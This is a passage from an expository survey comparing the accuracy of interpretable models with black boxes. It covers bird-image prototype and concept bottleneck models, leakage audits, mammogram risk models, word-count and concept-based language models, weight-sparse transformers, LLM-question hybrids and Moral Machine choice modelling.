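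Purity measures how consistently the patches matching a prototype show the same part of the bird, using part labels supplied by people. A purity of 1 means they always do. ProtoPNet has a purity of about 0.45, and ProtoPool, which is more accurate, has about 0.35. PIP-Net was designed to make its prototypes consistent and reaches 0.93, though Janusz and colleagues got only 0.34 when they ran a version with a coarser grid. ProtoQuant is nearly as accurate as a black box and has a purity of 0.47.

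Small changes to the picture, even in an irrelevant area, can also change which prototypes match. On a benchmark that makes such changes, ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, while ProtoQuant's fell only from 87.9% to 86.2%.

These faults can be partly repaired. *Personalized Interpretability* describes a way to split a mixed prototype in two, such as one for heads and one for wings. Splitting ten prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy. Someone must first notice the mixture, which they can do by looking at the matching patches.

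### Naming the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed a different design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", and then predicts the species from those concepts alone:

$$x\ \longrightarrow\ \hat c(x)=(\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_k)\ \longrightarrow\ \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The network fills in a table of concepts, and the final step $f$ predicts the species from that table. If $f$ is linear, a person can read how much each concept counts. A user who sees that the beak is straight can also correct the beak entry, and the model will recalculate the species.

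Early versions needed people to label the concepts in the training photographs. Many later ones ask a language model for a list of relevant concepts and use a network trained on captioned images to score how well each one fits a photograph. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a serious flaw in several of these. If the step from the network's internal numbers $z$ to the concepts is linear, and so is the step from concepts to classes, then

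$$\hat y=W_f\,(W_c\,z)=(W_fW_c)\,z=W z$$

With enough concepts, $W$ can be any matrix, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the network's internal numbers. The names of the concepts make no difference. Tapli and colleagues showed this by replacing the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of photographs correctly in a 100-category version of ImageNet.

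Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear layer before the concepts, and accuracy with random strings as concepts then fell by about 25 points. Even so, the model must still have been right on more than half of the photographs. The added layer also widened the accuracy gap. With sensible concepts the model scored 82.3%, against 91.3% for a linear classifier applied directly to the same network. Training the model to imitate that classifier raised its score to 85.5%.

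The gap depends heavily on which networks are used. When Tapli and colleagues tried other image networks and other ways of scoring the concepts, the best concept model for each image network was 0.4 to 1.2 points behind its black box. The most accurate reached 96.1%, against 96.6% for its black box. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports similar results with concepts that a program extracts from the black box itself. Its model matched the black box on three of six datasets, beat it on one, and came within two points on the other two. Nobody had to label those concepts, but a person still has to look at examples to work out what each one stands for.

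### Information hidden in the concepts

A concept score can carry information that its name doesn't mention. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the label $Y$ when

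$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true value of the concept and $\hat C_i$ is the model's version of it. For example, a network could give "red wing" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. A person would read both as "yes", but the final step can use the difference to tell the species apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model for classifying people as male or female in which the concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team. Leakage tends to help accuracy, so accuracy scores can't reveal it.

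Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tried to find out how much of concept models' accuracy on birds comes from the concepts. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict the species from the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while concept models that work from the photographs score above 70%.

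Part of the difference may be legitimate. A single online worker annotated each photograph, often carelessly, and an image can show degrees of redness that a yes-or-no mark can't record. But the audit found other sources. Researchers normally train models on labels decided by majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. A model can therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and predicting its labels, without examining the beak. These species labels agree with the marks on individual photographs only 82% of the time. The models in the audit matched the species labels about 95% of the time, so they must have been predicting many concepts that weren't visible in the photograph.

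Saralajew and colleagues then varied how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. When the network used the whole picture, a simple classifier identified the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. When each score had to come from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, accuracy fell to 43%, close to what is possible with the human marks. It fell further to 32% with 17-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Most of the whole-picture network's extra accuracy came from outside the patch needed to judge a concept such as "red wing".

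Some models also make predictions from information that their concept scores don't show. A concept embedding model keeps a list of numbers for each concept alongside the score it shows to the user. Saralajew and colleagues tested one that was 76.9% accurate, while a classifier that used only the visible scores was 69.7% accurate. The difference grew to 15 points when they trained on the marks for individual photographs. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring that part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

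Restricting each score to a small patch shows where the score comes from, but doesn't ensure that it comes from the right place. In the version with 33-pixel patches trained on species-wide labels, the scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, while those for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The head is the best clue to the species, so the model used it to predict the wings and tail as well. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the rate for body concepts to 46% but lowered the rate for head concepts to 59%. It also reduced the accuracy of a species classifier that used the scores, from 43% to 25%.

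Leakage scores also need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on two published measures, and one design scored almost zero on both. That design predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so hidden information in the concepts would not have helped it predict the label.

Some leakage may be worth having. Saralajew and colleagues agree with the researcher Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need additional information to be accurate. If 112 named features don't distinguish two species of gull, a model limited to those features has to guess. But when a model uses leaked information, its explanation leaves out part of the reason for its answer, and the user can't tell which part.

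### Mammograms

Breast-cancer screening is a more serious test than identifying birds. Mirai is a black box that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammograms. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, kept Mirai's early layers and replaced the rest with a single comparison of the left and right breasts. Their model measures how much each region differs from the matching region on the other side, and bases the risk score on the largest differences. A radiologist can see which region produced the score.

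On about 210,000 mammograms from nearly 82,000 patients, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71. Both losses are about three times the 0.017 that *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* treated as meaningful. Still, AsymMirai retains a remarkable amount of Mirai's performance with one comparison.

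The result is awkward for Rudin, who co-wrote the paper. Her 2025 argument was that the gap closes when the outcome is noisy and simple models can represent the complex one well. Whether a woman will develop cancer within five years is a noisy outcome, yet a gap remained, so the second condition probably failed. Asymmetry between the breasts captures much of what Mirai uses, but not all of it.

### Checking half of a model

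Critics can fairly object that the hard part of recognising a bird is deciding that a patch shows a curved beak, rather than adding up the evidence afterwards, and that these models leave the hard part as opaque as ever.

Rudin and colleagues reply that a person may be unable to follow how a network gets from pixels to a feature but can still check by eye whether it identified the right feature. In their example, one of a mammogram model's prototypes is text, such as a patient number left on some training images. A doctor would notice this at once, whereas a plain black box would give her no prototype to look at. They call models that allow this kind of check partially interpretable and prefer fully interpretable ones where possible, as with most tabular data.

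Checking by eye works well for prototypes, because the model shows the patch that it used. A person can spot a prototype that mixes heads with wings, just as they can spot a curve that treats asthma as protective. Checking by eye works less well for concept scores. A score of 0.9 for "curved beak" on a bird with a curved beak looks correct even when the model inferred it from the colour of the head. Catching that error takes a test such as blurring the beak, which few users will run.

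Advocates who say that interpretable image models lose no accuracy are comparing each model with the network it was built from, so their claim is about the decision rule. In the strongest recent comparisons, replacing a network's last step with an interpretable one lowered accuracy by between zero and about three points, while in mammography it lowered AUC by five points. The choice of feature stage matters at least as much. In experiments by Tapli and colleagues, a concept model built on the best image network beat the black boxes built on the other three.

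None of these designs extracts features in a way people can read. Even when Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept to a small patch of the image, a deep network still determined what the patch contained.

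## Language tasks

A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel. A news story that contains the word "goalkeeper" is probably about sport, wherever the word appears. An interpretable text model can therefore use the words themselves as features, instead of features built by a neural network. This works well for sorting texts by subject but badly for almost all harder language tasks.

### Topic and sentiment

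The standard readable model of text counts words and ignores their order. Researchers usually adjust the counts with a formula called TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words:

$$\text{tfidf}(w,d)=n_{w,d}\,\ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

Here $n_{w,d}$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in text $d$, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $N_w$ is the number that contain $w$. In a collection of 1,000 stories, a word that appears in all of them scores $\ln 1=0$, while a word found in only ten scores about 4.6 each time it occurs. Logistic regression, or a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits a weighted sum in a slightly different way, then gives each word a weight for each topic. A person can see which words pushed a story towards "sport", but the full list can run to tens of thousands of weights, too many to read in practice.

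Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, fitted logistic regression to TF-IDF scores for sequences of up to five words. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, report results on the same tasks for RoBERTa, a neural language model that they fine-tuned, meaning that they trained it further on labelled examples of each task. Logistic regression was 92.4% accurate and RoBERTa 95.1% at sorting news stories into four topics (the AG News dataset). They scored 95.4% and 97.8% at telling positive from negative Yelp reviews, and 98.7% and 99.2% at sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 types (DBpedia). The gap is between 0.5 and 2.7 points, though on Yelp the black box makes about half as many errors.

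Larger language models have a wider lead. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (2025) tests models on sorting entries from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications, by topic. It uses macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts every topic equally and is high only if a model finds most of a topic's entries without adding many wrong ones. The linear SVM scored 79.7, four smaller language models, including RoBERTa, scored between 81.1 and 81.7, and five large ones scored between 85.9 and 87.8, with Llama 3.1 highest. A random forest given the same TF-IDF scores as the SVM reached only 62.6, so a complicated model gains nothing here unless it also represents the text better.

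Methods based on word counts still do best on some tasks. On *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library-cataloguing tasks, the word-count method TF-IDF came first at identifying a text's register (its level or style of language) and third at assigning one of 21 subjects. The models with at least 335 million weights came second, fourth, seventh and fifteenth at assigning subjects. But a model with 335 million weights is small compared with those that led on DBLP.

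### Inference, question answering and writing

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words the same number of times. A model that only counts single words must give both sentences the same answer, so it will be right half the time on a dataset of such pairs that asks who got bitten. Counting pairs of neighbouring words solves this example, but not every case where meaning depends on word order.

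Natural language inference shows why an additive model of words can fail. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose each sentence is either "the man is asleep" or "the man is awake". The second follows from the first if they match and contradicts it if they don't. Neither sentence alone changes the odds of either answer, so an additive model can only guess. This is the parity problem with two features. Adding a term for each pair of words, one from each sentence, would solve it, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million such pairs.

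Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2015) tried something close to this in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Their classifier used single words, pairs of words from the two sentences, and measures of overlap, and was 78.2% accurate. Neural networks have since passed 90% on the same data. The 78.2% overstates what word features can do. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) showed a word-based classifier only the second sentence, which makes the task impossible in principle, and it was right 67% of the time. The people who wrote the sentences tended to use words that revealed the answer, such as "nobody" in contradictions.

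Question answering also requires facts that the question doesn't contain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for ordinary language models with seven or eight billion weights. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions where guessing scores 25%, Llama 3 8B scored 65.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose answers are numbers, guessing scores almost nothing and OLMo 2 7B scored 67.5%. Both models date from 2024 and are small by 2026 standards. No fully readable model comes close on either test, so the accuracy gap is nearly as large as the black box's lead over guessing.

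For writing, the nearest thing to a readable model is a table that records how often each word followed each sequence of earlier words. A person can check any of its predictions by looking up the counts. Researchers measure such models by perplexity, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

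*Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) reports a perplexity of 30.0 for a single neural network on a standard collection of news text, which means the network was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. A table of sequences up to five words long, with 1.1 billion entries, had a perplexity of 67.6. The table also predicts each word from at most the previous four, so it can't write a coherent paragraph.

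### Named concepts inside a language model

Since no readable model can do these tasks, some researchers have tried to make language models more readable. Sun and colleagues adapted the concept bottleneck, a method from image research that bases each prediction on named features such as "curved beak". They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A separate network scored how similar each text was to each concept. They trained a language model to reproduce those scores, then fitted a linear layer with mostly zero weights to predict the class from the scores.

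The table gives the percentage of test texts each model classified correctly. Film reviews come from a dataset called SST2.

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Concept model, uncorrected scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Concept model, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Concepts labelled by Llama 3 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
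| Logistic regression on word sequences | – | 95.4 | 92.4 | 98.7 |

The corrected version matches the black box to within about half a point, but the correction uses the right answers. During training, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a class other than the text's true one. A negative review that praises the food therefore gets a zero for "amazing flavours". As a result, the concept units learn partly to recognise the class, a form of the leakage found in image models. The accuracy is real, since the model sees no answers for the test texts, but the names of the units are less reliable than they look. On all three datasets that Zhang and colleagues also used, the concept model without the correction was less accurate than logistic regression on word sequences.

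Sun and colleagues tested the units by deleting the one named "overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about price. This suggests that the unit mostly tracked what it was named for, though its name doesn't explain the other 564 changes. Paid raters gave the corrected model's units 4.12 out of 5 for matching their names, against 2.75 for the version with concepts labelled by Llama 3.

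Writing needs more concepts than anyone can list, so for that task Sun and colleagues added unnamed units beside the named ones. To stop the unnamed units from duplicating the named concepts, they trained a classifier to guess the concept from those units and trained the units to make it fail. The named concepts were just the datasets' labels, such as the four news topics. Switching on a label usually produced text of that kind, with success rates between 76% and 95%, but the text was less fluent on three of the four datasets. Another language model, used as a judge, had a perplexity of 13.0 on the model's restaurant reviews, against 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. Sun and colleagues consider such differences small, because perplexity can reach 500 on broken text. A user can make this model write about sport but can't see why it chose any particular word.

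### A model with eight billion weights

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Their pipeline labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with about 33,000 concepts, and they trained a model called Steerling-8B on the labelled text. Just before it chooses a token, the model rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts. The score for a token $y$ is

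$$\ell_y=(\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon)\cdot W_y$$

where $\hat k$ is the contribution of the named concepts, $\hat u$ that of about 100,000 concepts the model formed for itself in training, $\varepsilon$ whatever the two leave out, and $W_y$ the list of weights for that token. Because this step only adds and multiplies, the score splits exactly into one amount per concept. If "Mediterranean cuisine" contributes 1.5 to the score for "olive", a user can subtract that amount and see which token the model would choose instead.

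A summary that Guide Labs (2026) published under the same title estimates how much computing each comparable model needed. The table combines those estimates with the benchmark scores, which are in per cent. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fills a blank in a sentence. The average also covers four other benchmarks. The guessing row is based on four options for three of the seven benchmarks, two options for two, and free answers for the other two.

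| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | WinoGrande | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 72.5 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 70.5 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 74.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 77.3 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
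| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 77.2 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's average score is about level with that of Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, and 8 to 16 points behind those of similar-sized models from 2024. The tie with Llama 2 depends on school maths, which Madsen and colleagues emphasised late in training. Without the maths benchmark GSM8K, Llama 2 would lead by 54.0 to 52.9. Madsen and colleagues rightly stress that every rival used more compute, but LLaDA used only about twice as much and scored ten points higher. LLaDA is also the closest rival in design, since both models fill in blanked-out tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

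After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a harder set of six benchmarks. Llama 2 7B averaged 27.9%, DeepSeek 7B 37.4% and Llama 3 8B 55.4%, so Steerling-8B trailed Llama 3 by about 22 points.

The models in these comparisons differ in data and compute as well as in whether they use concepts. Madsen and colleagues also trained much smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with more training. The layer's size supports this, since it takes up 89% of a model with ten million weights but only 4% of Steerling-8B. But they don't report results for an otherwise identical eight-billion-weight model without the layer, so nobody knows how much of the gap in the table comes from the concepts.

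By Madsen and colleagues' measure, the concept layer supplies about 88% of the model's output, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. For each token, the finished model may use up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. They also tried removing $\varepsilon$ from a smaller model so that everything would pass through the concepts, but the model lost enough capability that they kept $\varepsilon$. The loss seems to arise in training, since Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing $\varepsilon$ from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The many layers that work out which concepts apply remain opaque, and Guide Labs itself describes the result as "not a fully transparent model".

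### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network readable, not just its last step. A transformer, the usual design for language models, normally connects every unit in one layer to many units in the next. Gao and colleagues forced most of the connection weights to zero during training, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark when it opened with a single one. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still make it correctly.

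The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, another responds differently to single and double marks, and a later step finds the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets in ten tokens, an average of 0.2, and a flat list has one, an average of 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the network will wrongly treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it. Ordinary networks of similar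 ability made the same mistake, so studying the sparse network revealed a fault in black boxes whose circuits nobody had examined.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will probably never match the best models. For a network of fixed size, removing more connections made the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of remaining connections had simpler circuits and better predictions, but the team couldn't get past tens of millions of connections without losing readability. Explaining each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked those three because they looked simple.

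A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that people can interpret a substantial share of the remaining weights individually, which isn't true of ordinary networks. This is still far from understanding how thousands of weights together produce an answer.

### Plain questions and a short rule

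A hybrid design uses an opaque language model only to answer plain questions about a text, then applies a short, readable rule to the answers. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) used yes-or-no answers of this kind to predict people's brain activity as they took in language. Their approach outperformed an established interpretable method with very few questions.

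Suppose a program has to decide whether this restaurant review is positive: "The lobster was superb, but we waited an hour and the bill was absurd." A language model answers three yes-or-no questions about the review, and a logistic regression adds the weights of the questions answered yes to a constant of 0.2. The weights are invented for this example.

| Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
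| Does the review praise the food? | yes | +2.0 |
| Does it complain about waiting? | yes | −1.0 |
| Does it say the price was too high? | yes | −1.5 |

The total is 0.2 + 2.0 − 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.3, which corresponds to a 43% chance that the review is positive, so the program classifies it as negative. If the language model had misunderstood "absurd" and answered no to the last question, the total would have been 1.2 and the chance 77%. The program would then have wrongly classified the review as positive, even though its arithmetic would have been just as easy to follow.

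Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the questions as well as answer them. The model proposed ten yes-or-no questions and answered them for 400 training texts, and a logistic regression learned the weights. Over 15 rounds, the program showed the model which texts the regression got wrong and which questions were useless, and prompted it for replacements. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. The emotion task has seven categories, and the credit task uses FICO's home-equity data rewritten as text.

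| Method | AG News | Emotions | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 80.0 | 31.3 | 62.3 |
| Ten questions, first attempt | 82.7 | 34.7 | 65.3 |
| Ten questions, after 15 rounds | 81.3 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
| Language model decides directly | 89.7 | 38.7 | 50.7 |

On news, the hybrid scored more than eight points lower than the language model did when it decided by itself. The hybrid's lead on emotions is too small to trust, because each test set had only 100 texts. It won by a wide margin on credit risk because the black box did no better than chance, calling about 80% of applicants risky when half were. The credit features are thresholds such as "net fraction of revolving burden above 40", which an ordinary program can check without a language model. Models fitted directly to FICO's columns reached about 74% accuracy, but they learned from thousands of applicants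 instead of 400.

Butler and colleagues didn't compare the hybrid with a fine-tuned black box. In Sun and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned RoBERTa was 95.1% accurate on AG News, 12 to 14 points above the ten questions, but it was trained on far more than 400 texts. The row "Concepts labelled by Llama 3" in the earlier table shows a related design. Llama 3 judged which concepts applied to 1,000 texts per dataset, and a concept model trained on those judgements was 0.7 to 5.4 points less accurate than RoBERTa. This isn't a true hybrid, because Llama 3 didn't answer questions about each new text. Labelling every DBpedia text for every concept would have taken about 267 million requests to a language model. Sun and colleagues also used 208 to 476 concepts per task, too many for a short rule.

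Using only a few questions limits any question-based method. Ten yes-or-no answers allow only 1,024 combinations, and the rule has to give the same verdict to every text with the same combination. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) notes that question-based methods usually need many detailed questions, which makes the result hard for a person to interpret. It arranges the questions in levels, with broad ones at the top. When only a few questions are allowed, the broad ones work better than a random choice of detailed ones.

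### What the answers hide

A person can check an answer by reading the text. But as with the concept scores for birds, a correct answer can come from the wrong clue. For example, a model might correctly answer that a review complains about the price because the review sounds angry.

Language models can give wrong answers even in the examples papers use to illustrate their methods. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) uses the sentence "Apple is a technology company" and asks whether it is about AI, sports or food. The language model answers yes for AI and no for the other two. The sentence doesn't mention AI, yet any rule built on these answers would treat the yes as a fact. Butler and colleagues warn that unreliable answers can corrupt a transparent rule, and recommend measuring the accuracy of the answers separately from that of the verdicts.

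The wording of the questions determines how much stays hidden. Butler and colleagues told the language model to avoid features that need subjective judgement and to look for specific words, phrases or names. One of the resulting emotion features is whether a text contains words such as "nervous", "worried" or "terrified". Little is hidden there, because a simple word search could almost replace the feature, but a text can express fear without any of those words. Asking "Is the writer afraid?" would catch more of these texts, but it would leave the difficult part of the judgement to the black box, as a question about cruelty would for a moral story.

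### Whether the gap has narrowed

Over the last two years, the accuracy gap has grown for word-counting models, which have barely changed while language models have improved. On DBLP, the linear SVM is two points behind the best of the smaller language models and eight behind Llama 3.1. Hybrids avoid some of this growth because they improve whenever the model that answers the questions does, but researchers haven't tested one on the same task over several years.

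Models with named concepts have advanced. In late 2024, Sun and colleagues made a text generator by attaching a handful of concepts to a ready-made Llama 3. By 2026, Madsen and colleagues had trained a model with 33,000 concepts from the start and matched an ordinary model from 2023, which puts models with named concepts roughly three years behind at this size. It is hard to say the accuracy gap has narrowed, because Sun and colleagues didn't report scores on the same benchmarks. The opaque part of the network is also as large as before.

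### Whether a readable model exists

Failing to build a readable model for these tasks doesn't prove that none exists. The example of the dog and the man applies only to models that count single words, and a model with a feature for who did the biting would get every case right. The inefficiency of sparse networks is also weak evidence against readable models, since Gao and colleagues attribute it partly to training methods and software that they expect to improve. Their work gives some reason for optimism, because a fault they found by reading a sparse network turned up in ordinary ones too. This suggests that both count brackets by a similar method, simple enough to explain in a few sentences.

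They chose very easy tasks, however, and concede that more capable models may do complex ones in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". For some tasks there is reason to expect this, apart from anyone's failure to find a simple description. A model that can answer exam questions in law, medicine and history has to contain a great many facts, so it can't be short. It could still be readable in the way an encyclopaedia is, if a person could trace each answer to the entries behind it without reading the rest.

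Natural language inference depends much less on stored facts. Logicians have written explicit rules for parts of it, such as "if every guest left, then any particular guest left". Nobody knows how many more rules it would take to match a neural network on ordinary sentences, or whether a person could still follow them.

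## Moral choices recorded as fixed features

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the scores to that psychologist's judgements, then compared the formula's answers and the psychologist's with the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the formulas did slightly better than the psychologists (a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnosis, against 0.28). A formula always gives the same answer to the same scores, which a tired or distracted person may not.

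Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that the exact weights hardly mattered. Formulas with random weights did about as well as the judges, or better, as long as each weight had the right sign. This helps anyone who wants a short formula, but if many sets of weights fit, a good fit can't show which weights a person used, or whether the person added anything up. Psychologists say only that the judge decides "as if" by a weighted sum.

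Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, show the problem with a judge they programmed to decide which of two patients gets a kidney. The judge gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to any patient with dependents, and one to any patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise. Logistic regression predicted 74% of its choices, only two percentage points fewer than a model that can represent thresholds. But the regression gives every year of waiting the same weight, so someone reading it would wrongly conclude that the judge counts the third year as much as the seventh.

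### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral choices is stored as a table of features. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) ran the Moral Machine, an online game in which players chose which of two groups a self-driving car would kill. Players in more than 200 countries made about forty million choices. The pictures drew on twenty kinds of character, including a boy, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog, and some showed a crossing signal.

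Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15.2 million choices in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians. Their readable model gives each side a value:

$$v_{\text{side}}=\sum_i u_i\,n_i+\sum_m \lambda_m f_m,\qquad P(\text{save left})=\frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}}+e^{v_{\text{right}}}}$$

$n_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side, and $u_i$ is the utility of each one. The $f_m$ are yes-or-no facts that a moral principle might make relevant, and $\lambda_m$ is the strength of the principle. The second formula, the softmax rule, turns the values of the two sides into a probability. The model starts with two principles. A side loses value if the car has to swerve to save it, and it loses value if its pedestrians are crossing illegally.

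Suppose a girl is worth 1.2, a man 0.7 and a dog 0.2, and swerving subtracts 0.3 (these numbers are invented). Swerving to save a girl and a dog then scores 1.1, and staying on course to save two men scores 1.4. The model predicts that 43% of players will save the girl and the dog.

The black box was a small neural network with three layers of 32 units and more than 3,000 weights. It received the same facts but could combine them in any way, and it could give a girl on the left a different value from a girl on the right. The table gives results on dilemmas not used in training.

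| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Principles only | 63.0 | 0.631 |
| Utilities only ("utilitarian") | 71.9 | 0.779 |
| Both ("hybrid") | 75.6 | 0.814 |
| Hybrid after round 1 of additions | 76.0 | 0.823 |
| After round 2 | 76.4 | 0.825 |
| After round 3 | 76.4 | 0.829 |
| After round 4 (final readable model) | 76.8 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8 | 0.833 |
| Table of the most common answers | 80.4 | 0.890 |

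The hybrid has 22 weights and trails the network by 1.2 points, and even that gap appears only with a great deal of data. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, an earlier analysis of 12.5 million choices, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) found that the network did worse than the choice models on datasets the size of a laboratory experiment and overtook them only at around 100,000 choices. Estimation error would produce this pattern.

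### Finding the missing rules

The two models' scores were close enough that Agrawal and colleagues could use the network as a guide to what the hybrid lacked. The obvious method is to look at the dilemmas where the readable model is furthest from the players' answers. The trouble is that some of those answers are noise. Let $y$ be the recorded answer, $f$ the true tendency of people to choose one side, $g$ the readable model's prediction and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Then

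$$\mathbb E\big[(y-g)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(f-g)^2\big]+\sigma^2$$

The last term does not depend on the readable model's mistakes. If the network's prediction $\hat f$ replaces $y$, the term becomes $\mathbb E[2(f-g)(\hat f-f)+(\hat f-f)^2]$, which shrinks as the network gets closer to the truth. With enough data it falls below $\sigma^2$, and the network's predictions then show the readable model's errors better than the answers do. Nobody can observe $f$, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed this had happened once the network predicted better than the readable model.

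The hybrid disagreed most with the raw data on a dilemma in which a car is heading for four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. Of 649 players, 99.4% chose to kill the people, compared with between 11% and 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. The network predicted 17% and the hybrid 12%. Ordinary disagreement between players can't explain the gap, so the most likely cause is a recording error or one person answering repeatedly. A researcher who trusted the raw answers would have tried to explain a preference for saving the animals that probably didn't exist.

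The largest disagreements between the hybrid and the network made more sense. Many involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. Most players saved the person, but the hybrid added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, so it favored saving the animal. Other errors involved the old and the young. In round 1 the researchers therefore added a term for each of six contrasts: humans against animals, old against young, more lives against fewer, male against female, fat against fit, and high status against low.

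Round 2 added finer contrasts, such as pregnant women or doctors against everyone else, and split the age contrast into several. Rounds 3 and 4 let each contrast depend on which side the car was heading for, on who was crossing legally, and on both together. The researchers stopped when they could bring the readable model's scores no closer to the network's.

A person had to look at the errors in each round and name what they had in common. This keeps out features that predict well by accident, but it also means another team might have made a different list. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes a way to automate parts of the procedure.

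### Criminals, children and the benefit of the doubt
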